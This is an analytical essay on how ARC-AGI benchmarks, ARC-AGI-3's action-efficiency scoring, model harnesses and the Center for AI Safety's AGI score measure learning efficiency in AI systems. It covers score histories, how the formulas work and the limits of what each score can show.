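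Today's systems, however, have very unequal priors. The score is not adjusted for how much pretraining a model has had or how many practice puzzles its developers generated for it. Chollet wrote in 2019 that testers should not use this kind of test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. By that standard, a large language model's ARC score is not a valid measure of its intelligence. ARC also doesn't measure generalisation difficulty, as Chollet acknowledges.

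Even if all test-takers had equal priors, testing them after three demonstrations would measure only one point on their learning curves. A system that needs one demonstration gets the same mark as one that needs all three, and a system that would have succeeded with a fourth gets nothing. Chollet suggested letting the test-taker keep asking for new inputs, with feedback on each answer, until it was reliably correct, and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. He considered this a more direct measure of intelligence as he defined it, but neither ARC-AGI-1 nor ARC-AGI-2 works that way. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version released in 2026, comes closer by counting a player's actions in unfamiliar games.

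The demonstrations also stay in view while the solver works, so it doesn't need to remember them. Finding the rule is inductive reasoning, and the puzzles were designed to resemble Raven's matrices. Like the matrices, ARC doesn't measure whether a solver retains what it has worked out. It also doesn't measure whether solving one puzzle helps with the next. ARC is therefore mainly a test of inductive reasoning from very few examples.

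### From 20% to 91%

In the first competition, in 2020, the winning entry solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by program search. A basic program search starts with a library of simple operations on grids, such as rotating a shape or filling an area with colour. The computer combines these operations into many short programs, runs each on the demonstration inputs, and discards any that fail to reproduce the outputs. It then runs a surviving program on the test input. This method guesses and checks rules mechanically, and can test far more guesses than a person could. Longer programs are harder to find because the number of possible programs grows extremely fast with their length.

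The foundation launched its own competition in 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best private score of 53.5% that year, while ARC Prize (2024) puts the state of the art at 55.5%, up from 33% before the competition. The advance came from test-time training, in which a system updates a neural network's weights on a puzzle's demonstrations before answering. Typically, the system hides one demonstration's output and trains the network to predict it from the others. Rotating the grids and swapping their colours turns three demonstrations into hundreds of practice examples.

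Test-time training changes a system's weights during the test, so the system is literally learning as it takes the test. An entrant could measure that learning by running the same network with and without the updates, but the competition score covers only the run with them. The system also typically resets its weights before the next puzzle, so it doesn't carry over what it learned.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made progress on ARC-AGI-1 at about the same time using a different method. They produce long chains of intermediate reasoning before answering, while their weights stay fixed. Chollet and Knoop's foundation regards this as the first sign of fluid reasoning in language models. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, models without such reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

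ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and scores dropped. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won that year's competition with a score of 24%, using a fairly small language model, test-time training and many synthetic puzzles. Other entrants used language models to improve program search. Jeremy Berman's system wrote candidate rules in English, tested them on the demonstrations, and revised the more promising ones over several rounds. Eric Pang's system did the same with Python programs and built up a library of useful pieces of code. Chollet and colleagues call these methods and test-time training "refinement loops" because each one repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback from the demonstrations.

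Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the largest commercial models. Outside the competition, the start-up Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to solve 75% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2025. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) calls this score well above human performance, but that comparison depends on whether "human performance" means the average person or the best of several.

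The competition entries caught up within a year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system took first place with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in results the foundation announced on December 4, 2026. Four teams exceeded 85%, the grand prize target, which nobody had reached in either of the two previous years.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses a separate set of puzzles. Several copies of an openly available language model each write and test programs for a puzzle in their own workspaces, and another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The model has 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), compared with 4 billion for the 2025 winner, and Frieder had to compress it heavily to fit the permitted hardware. Frieder attributes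 the result to many complementary choices in design and training. Using a much stronger pretrained model was probably one of the important ones. The competition rules limit computing time and hardware, but not how much a model learned beforehand.

### What cost per task adds

The foundation also reports how much each system's computation costs per puzzle, because a system can raise its score by generating an enormous number of candidate answers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots accuracy against this cost. In an extreme example given by Chollet and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle using 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while its Deep Think version used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

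Costs vary widely across these ARC-AGI-2 results. The last result comes from *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* by Case and Danger, who built AlexNot, a program-search system that uses no neural network.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's harness (public puzzles) | 75% | Under $8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
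| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| NVIDIA's 2025 winner (private puzzles) | 24% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot (public puzzles) | 13% | $0.000035 |

The systems did not all attempt the same puzzles, so small differences in accuracy mean little. Their costs differ far more than their accuracy. Poetiq's harness added 23 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's score but made each puzzle 38 times as expensive. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than 1,000-fold in efficiency.

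Cost per puzzle measures a different kind of efficiency from the one in Chollet's formula. In 2019 he listed computation, time and energy as further quantities a tester might measure, separate from how well a system uses information. All the systems in the table received the same kind of evidence, a few demonstrations per puzzle, so the cost mainly reflects how much computation each one used. A cloud provider could halve a system's cost by cutting its prices, without making the system a better learner. Cost per puzzle also leaves out whatever the developers spent on pretraining and practice puzzles. It is a useful check on brute force, but it doesn't account for a system's priors.

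### Practice on millions of similar puzzles

The foundation suspects that leading models were trained extensively on ARC tasks. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those values, but the prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model.

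That conclusion is reasonable but limited. ARC's colour code is public, so a model can know it without having seen any of the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also say they can't quantify how much familiarity with the format raised the score. The "semi-private" puzzles that the foundation uses for its leaderboards could leak more directly, because the foundation has had to send them to the companies whose models it tests. Chen's 91.25% comes from the fully private set, which avoids this risk.

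Keeping puzzles private doesn't prevent practice on very similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve new ARC-style puzzles, check the answers with a program, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, the model would have seen something close to almost any rule a human designer is likely to think of. The foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. It offers little direct evidence beyond the colour code, and it made the argument while introducing a replacement benchmark. But the method works on a smaller scale, since NVIDIA's winning team openly relied on synthetic puzzles.

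Chollet tried to prevent this in 2019. He wanted tasks for which developers could not generate new data at will, so that nobody could practise in advance, and he believed that ARC's hand-made puzzles met this condition. They no longer do, because language models can now write new puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* still says that no prior knowledge or previously learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1, which is hard to reconcile with its account of dense training a few pages later.

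In the formula, this kind of practice increases a system's priors and reduces the puzzles' generalisation difficulty. System X could become more like System Z, with higher accuracy but a lower result for intelligence. Its accuracy would still reflect some reasoning, because each private puzzle has its own rule and the system has to work out which combination of familiar ideas fits the demonstrations. But that accuracy would no longer be good evidence that the system can learn an unfamiliar kind of task from three examples.

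Systems without pretraining give a rough idea of how much the priors contribute. One very small network that starts from scratch on every puzzle solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that ARC remains a good test of data efficiency for models like this one, if one ignores language models and systems that rely on large amounts of synthetic data.

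### Does ARC measure more than skill at ARC?

Some critics consider the test too narrow, regardless of how a system was trained. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's approach may define general intelligence so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles. ARC is open to this criticism because it uses only coloured grids, but Chollet's formula is not, because it averages over whatever range of tasks the tester chooses.

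Chollet originally argued that a system able to solve ARC as well as people do could learn many other tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He based this partly on human intelligence tests, which resemble ARC and predict people's performance on a wide range of mental work. He also called the claim highly speculative and compared it with earlier hopes that chess programs would lead to general intelligence. The comparison with people is weak support because, as Chollet himself noted, a person's skill at a puzzle reflects a general ability to learn, while a machine's may not.

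The foundation has since replied by citing the benchmark's record, which *ARC-AGI-3* presents as evidence of predictive power. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low for years while language models improved on most other tests, then rose when reasoning models appeared. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 coincided with the spread of AI agents that could do useful programming work. The timing suggests that the puzzles were sensitive to a broader change in what models could do. But these are only one or two episodes, and neither shows that a system that beats another on ARC will also be better at anything else.

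Chollet and his colleagues also don't treat success on ARC as proof of AGI. They would accept that AGI exists once people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI, so they keep producing new versions of the benchmark. On this view, the low ARC scores of models that could pass professional exams revealed a real weakness, and a high score shows only that a model no longer has that weakness. This is a good answer to the critics, but anyone who gives it can no longer claim that an ARC score measures general intelligence.

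To settle whether ARC measures learning efficiency, psychologists would check whether its scores predict performance on other tasks. In 2019, Chollet listed the lack of such a study among ARC's weaknesses and proposed doing one once AI systems could solve the puzzles. The winning entries from 2026 are open source and run offline, so researchers could now adapt them to other kinds of task and measure how many examples they need.

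## ARC-AGI-3: counting actions in unfamiliar games

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Their score depends on how many moves they need to finish each level, compared with the number needed by people who were also playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls this the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the ARC-AGI series. Unlike solvers of the earlier grid puzzles, players gather their own evidence, and the moves they use to do so count against their score.

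No leading model scored above about 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. That gap comes entirely from the harness, which is software outside the model. The perfect score is strong evidence that a current system can learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as people typically need, but we can infer little from it about how much the system's earlier training contributed.

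### A game without instructions

One of the public games, known only by the code name tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player doesn't know this. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and language models receive it as text. A game may use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on individual cells. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, prints the whole prompt for language models. According to the prompt, the model is playing a game, its goal is to win, it should reply with an action, and its reply will carry over to the next turn.

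The player starts by pressing a key. If one small shape moves and nothing else does, that shape is probably the player's piece, and a few more keypresses will show which way each key moves it. The player then has to guess the goal, perhaps by steering the piece toward whatever looks out of place. If the guess is right, the level ends. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

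The levels build on one another. tu93 has nine, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra handled them when it could write and run its own code. The model first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added programs for the rules of combat and the moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the screen. A player who reaches the patrols without understanding the controls has little chance.

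Designers made the first level of each game easy enough that random keypresses sometimes win it, with a 1 in 355 chance in the game ls20. They rejected later levels that random play could beat within a million steps. They also rejected games that scaled up a single idea from level to level, because they wanted the difficulty to come from combining what the player had already learned.

The games assume only basic physics and the Core Knowledge used in the grid puzzles, such as the persistence of objects and simple geometry. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they don't rely on cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the collection. To check for overlap within the collection, they looked for one program that could solve two games and was less than half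 as long as two separate solutions combined. If such a program existed, the games probably had too much in common.

Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and reserved for the annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The foundation excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves.

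### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. An action is any command that the player submits to the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model are free. For each level the system completes, the formula is:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took. If people need 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores (20/40)² = 0.25, and one that takes 200 scores 0.01. In an official run, however, the system that needs 200 would score zero, because the foundation stops an attempt at five times the median human count, here 100 actions. It sets this limit because testing a model on the whole set costs tens of thousands of dollars.

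Without the square, a system that took twice as many actions as people would still earn half marks, which the foundation considered too generous. It adapted the idea from a robotics measure that scores whether a robot reaches its destination and how directly.

The limit of 1.15 prevents a single lucky level from dominating the score. Without it, a system that found a trick to finish a 20-action level in 2 actions would have a ratio of 10, which squares to 100. The technical report's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.

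Later levels count for more. The first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. The report illustrates this with five levels, although its games have at least six. Suppose a system plays a five-level game as follows:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
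| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.03, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 27%. A system that finishes four of five levels can therefore score quite low. The score for the whole game is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%, so efficiency on the first four levels cannot make up for missing the fifth. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

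Under the formula, a system can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although the foundation describes 100% as meaning that the system matched or beat the baseline on all of them. For example, a system that earned the maximum of 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game could use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get 100%. The foundation raised the cap above 100% so that one weak level would lower the overall score less.

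### What people did

The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they solved. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, though the foundation's separate account of the human data lists 458 participants. People had one attempt at each game, and the typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. They received the same brief prompt as the models, and nobody told them that the test was related to AI.

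A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. This is what the foundation means by calling ARC-AGI-3 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person can't necessarily solve all the games. In ARC Prize's results for the public set, which contains the easier games, all ten players completed r11l but only two of 14 completed bp35. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

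The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level. The foundation first used the second-best player's action count, but found that this made luck too important, because in at least one game an early choice could put the lowest possible count out of reach. In April 2026 it switched to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. It estimated that together the changes would add about half a percentage point to scores. The scores it announced at launch predate the changes, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and later models use the median.

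When the number of finishers is even, the foundation takes the slower of the two middle players. Only two of the 14 players finished the last level of bp35, so the slower of them sets the baseline, which is a small sample. Because successful players set the human baseline, an average person falls well short of it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's published game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the test was hard, but the logs are public, so anyone can check the calculation. A chart with humans at 100% and models near zero follows the formula but exaggerates how far the models of early 2026 were behind an ordinary person.

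### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. Their successors did little better. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1%, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 set a new record of 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% in July. The table shows how official scores rose from there. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer supplies.

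| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on November 18 as the first by any model.

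OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and described the benchmark as saturated. Many news stories compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large improvement.

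The foundation also compared how many actions GPT-6 Astra and people took. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort, where it scored 98.6%, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. The safer reading is that Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player, rather than people in general. The comparison doesn't cover Astra's play with the standard harness.

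Before the launch, the foundation expected that an AI system might eventually finish the games but would still need far more exploration than a person. Brute-force systems do need that much, but frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to work out its rules and then play it about as efficiently as people. If that is right, the score mostly reflects how many levels a model completes, and the squared ratio adds less information than its designers had hoped.

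### What each harness keeps

A game can take hundreds of actions, and how much of the game a model can remember depends largely on its harness.

The official test used software, called a harness, to pass the grids to the model and return its actions, although the foundation originally described the test as having no harness. The foundation had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and attributed their low scores to recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI later examined GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and found another cause. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and the brief notes that accompanied them, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 grids at a time.

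OpenAI had good reason to be puzzled by the scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen and had beaten a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. In ARC-AGI-3, the model was a little like H.M., the patient who could still reason after losing his memory. If what a player has worked out keeps being erased during a test, its score will show a failure to learn even if it reasons well.

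OpenAI then ran the model on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaced old material with a summary when the conversation grew too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed.

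The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the standard one as carrying forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter instead preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's results differ strikingly between them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
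| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, it hardly matters how much the model reasons before each move. According to TNW, Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Since there was no reasoning to retain, most of that gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game. Record-keeping may also explain an odd result in the standard column, where no reasoning beat low reasoning. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

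Better memory also lowered the cost. Astra's 62.7% score cost about $26,000, and its 99.9% score cost about $19,000. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was 3.66 times as fast.

### Does the score belong to the model?

The foundation originally argued for a minimal harness because a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task. It also had evidence that scores obtained with such help can mislead. A team at Duke University designed a harness around three of the public games. It let the model search its own history with code. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another public game, bp35, it scored 0% either way. The harness evidently helped with some games and not others, so the model's best score with it was weak evidence of how the model would do on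 a new game.

This argument works well against harnesses built for the benchmark but is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can switch them on. They also make the test more like the one people took, since the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. The foundation's remaining reason for the standard harness is that it gives every company's model the same interface, which a buyer comparing two companies' models may want. But the adapter score is the better guide to whether a current AI system can learn a new game efficiently.

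The standard harness also favours models that are good at writing notes to themselves. In the spring, the foundation had to reword its prompt to invite such notes explicitly. It regards deciding what to keep as part of what it is testing, which is reasonable because good note-taking helps people learn too. But this means a low score may come from poor notes, slow learning or both.

Like other learning scores, an ARC-AGI-3 score measures the model and harness together, and both affect it. Changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 55 percentage points with the standard harness, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. TNW observes that OpenAI sells a model, while the 99.9% score came from a model combined with a harness. That is a fair criticism of how people quoted the figure, though customers who use the model with the same settings get much the same system.

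Purpose-built harnesses pushed scores on the public games close to 100% months before any model reached that level officially. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a system called Schema, in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Schema scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which gave the system a second try that the human players didn't get. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

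The foundation's annual offline competition has a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder describes an entry that scored 75.56% on its public leaderboard. The entry's agents make a few moves at a time to test a hypothesis about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which they can still use when the context fills up and a new one begins. The agents learn about a game only through their context and these files, without training on the test games. However, one submission used weights that had already been adjusted by reinforcement learning. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

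The same lab had won a preview competition in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. Its entry was a small neural network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It tried as many of those actions as it could, relying on chance to win. Frieder's agents instead try to work out the rules. The two results aren't directly comparable because the games and the scoring have changed since.

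### What an action count leaves out

By counting actions, ARC-AGI-3 does better than most other benchmarks on the first of the four questions about learning tests, whether a test varies or counts experience. The foundation records the count for every level, so researchers can also see where a player slows down or gets stuck. But the count is only a rough measure of learning, since players use actions both to find out how a game works and to carry out a plan once they know.

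Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 18 actions. People take 20, so they use 2 actions for learning. A system that takes 40 uses 22 for learning, 11 times as many. On another level, people also take 20 actions, but the shortest solution takes 4. People use 16 actions for learning, and a system that takes 40 uses 36, or 2.25 times as many. The system earns 0.25 on both levels.

The foundation has estimates of the shortest solutions, and its technical report treats the extra actions in people's best first attempts as exploration. It could report the same difference for AI systems. Until it does, we can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions than people because it learned the rules from less evidence or because it wasted fewer moves afterwards. Astra's notes suggest that planning was at least part of the reason. In the game s5i5, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms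 by clicking on controls, Astra invented a compact notation for the state of the board and wrote out sequences of changes before making them.

The score counts actions but not thinking, which helps AI systems more than people. A model that has written an accurate copy of a game can try thousands of moves in the copy and submit only the ones that work. The human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter. The foundation acknowledges this difference in its tests where Astra could run code, and treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Even without code, Astra's run at 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

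This is acceptable in a measure of learning efficiency, because a learner that thinks hard about a few observations is using experience efficiently. But it means a score of 100% doesn't show that the learner is efficient in general.

The score also leaves out pretraining, which is a more serious problem for comparing learners. Private games and the ban on letters and symbols keep out some prior knowledge, but a model may still have learned a great deal about how games work. It may also have practised on large numbers of similar games, as the foundation suspects happened with the grid puzzles. The foundation promises to discount gains from such targeting "to the extent possible", but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say how much of the jump between July and September came from better general learning and how much from practice on similar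 games.

In an experiment by the software company Agno, a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on public games when it started from nothing. With notes made by a stronger model, it scored 96.42 and used about a third as many tokens. The stronger model had done the exploring, which the action count left out, so the score rose even though the small model hadn't become a better learner. Training on similar games could have a similar but smaller effect, and it would be much harder to detect than a file of notes.

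The benchmark tests retention only within a game. Later levels depend on earlier ones, so a player has to remember what it has learned for perhaps several hundred moves. Nothing carries over to the next game, because the designers made the games as different as they could. Players also don't return to a game such as tu93 a week later to see whether they handle its patrols more easily, so measuring learning across sessions requires other tests.

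The games also give clearer feedback than many real-world tasks. ARC Prize describes their mechanics and goals as deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single trial can show what a key does. Someone learning which customers will pay their bills, or which treatment suits a patient, usually needs many more observations to separate a real pattern from chance. Each game also has a definite end, so a player that reaches it knows its guess about the goal was right. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra's result impressive but says it is unknown how robust the underlying ability is. Marcus expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks and better performance where answers are easy to verify. ARC-AGI-3 can't test that prediction because all its answers are easy to verify.

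### What a perfect score proves

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. When it introduced its human data in April, it said AGI will have arrived when a system can learn like a human, and presented the data as proof that this hadn't happened yet. Five months later, Astra was learning the games in fewer moves than the median successful player, and the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking.

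The foundation can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts, because it had said at launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. Its definition covers any skill, while the benchmark covers one kind of game. The April statement was the mistake, because if efficient play isn't enough to establish AGI, inefficient play wasn't enough to rule it out, especially when the harness was deleting much of what the models had worked out.

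Scores with the Provider Adapter are now almost at the maximum, and the cap keeps them from reflecting efficiency gains beyond the human baseline. Scores with the standard harness still differ among the leading models. The foundation aims to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, wants tasks that require new ideas. Coming up with new ideas is a different ability from learning with little experience, so a harder test of invention won't necessarily be a better test of learning efficiency.

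## The Center for AI Safety's AGI score

In October 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, proposed a way to score how close an AI system is to general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The team adapted its categories from the CHC model of human abilities, and Kevin McGrew, who helped develop that model, is a co-author. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

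The score covers far more kinds of task than the ARC-AGI benchmarks and has a separate category for retaining new material. But that category doesn't measure how much study the system needed, and a system that scored zero in it could still get 90% overall.

### Ten abilities worth 10% each

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
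| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving algebra and calculus problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Completing a Raven's matrix | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a short list, then reversing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Naming a face first seen two days earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
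| Visual processing | Matching a rotated shape to the original | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copying a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A third of the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero, and none came from memory storage.

Each ability breaks down into smaller ones worth a few points, usually with a pass mark for each. Induction, for example, is worth 4 of the 10 points for reasoning. The tester gives the system Raven's matrices in two forms, as images and as verbal descriptions. On each form, a system earns 1 point for reaching the human median or 2 for reaching the 90th percentile. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a commentary by one of the paper's co-authors and an editor, report that top models score 15 to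 40 points higher on the verbal descriptions than on the images. They conclude that the models' remaining weakness is probably in perception, not reasoning. That is plausible, since the logic of a puzzle is the same in both forms.

A well-educated adult might not score 100%. Full marks require undergraduate probability, multivariate calculus and competition-level algebra, as well as a top-decile result on the matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. They report no overall score for people, so the scale has no measured human baseline.

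Both scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and later totals from anyone else are hard to find. This gap mattered in September 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in response to the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or test, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

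### What the memory tasks measure

Hendrycks and colleagues describe long-term memory storage as the ability to continually learn new information. They link it to the CHC model's learning efficiency factor (Gl), which they call "long-term storage". Their tasks fit that name better than "learning efficiency".

The 10 points cover three kinds of memory:

- Associative memory (4 points) includes matching names to faces or voices, following a user's stated preferences and carrying out a procedure the system has been taught, such as an invented cipher.
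- Meaningful memory (3 points) includes recalling the plot of a new 3,000-word story and summarising past conversations.
- Verbatim memory (3 points) includes reproducing a phone number, a limerick or a diagram.

The tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in another, after what the paper calls 48 hours' or a week's "worth of experiences". The model cannot use external tools such as internet search. Because the second session is new, a language model cannot look back at the material in its context. The delay is much longer than the half-hour or so common in human tests. However, a model has no experiences while nobody is using it, so the tester has to decide how much other material amounts to 48 hours' worth.

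Most of the tasks control well for prior knowledge, since an invented person or cipher can't have appeared in a model's pretraining data. The film task is an exception unless the tester picks an obscure film, because the plot of a famous one may be in that data.

Unlike psychologists' word-pair tasks, these tasks don't control or count how many times a system is shown the material, although Hendrycks and colleagues do specify the delay. A system that needs fifty explanations to learn a cipher would get the same mark as one that needs a single explanation. This matters particularly for the word-list task, in which the system sees 10 to 20 words and two days later must recall at least 90% of them while adding few that weren't on the list. Few people could do that after seeing 20 words once, but many could after enough study. Testers could easily fix this by recording how many times a system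 had to be shown the material before it passed.

The reasoning section includes a better measure of learning efficiency, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, but it is worth a single point. In this test, a person sorts cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The examiner doesn't reveal the sorting rule and says only whether each choice is right. Later, the examiner changes the rule without warning, and the person has to notice the change and work out the new rule. A system earns the point by making fewer than 15 errors in total.

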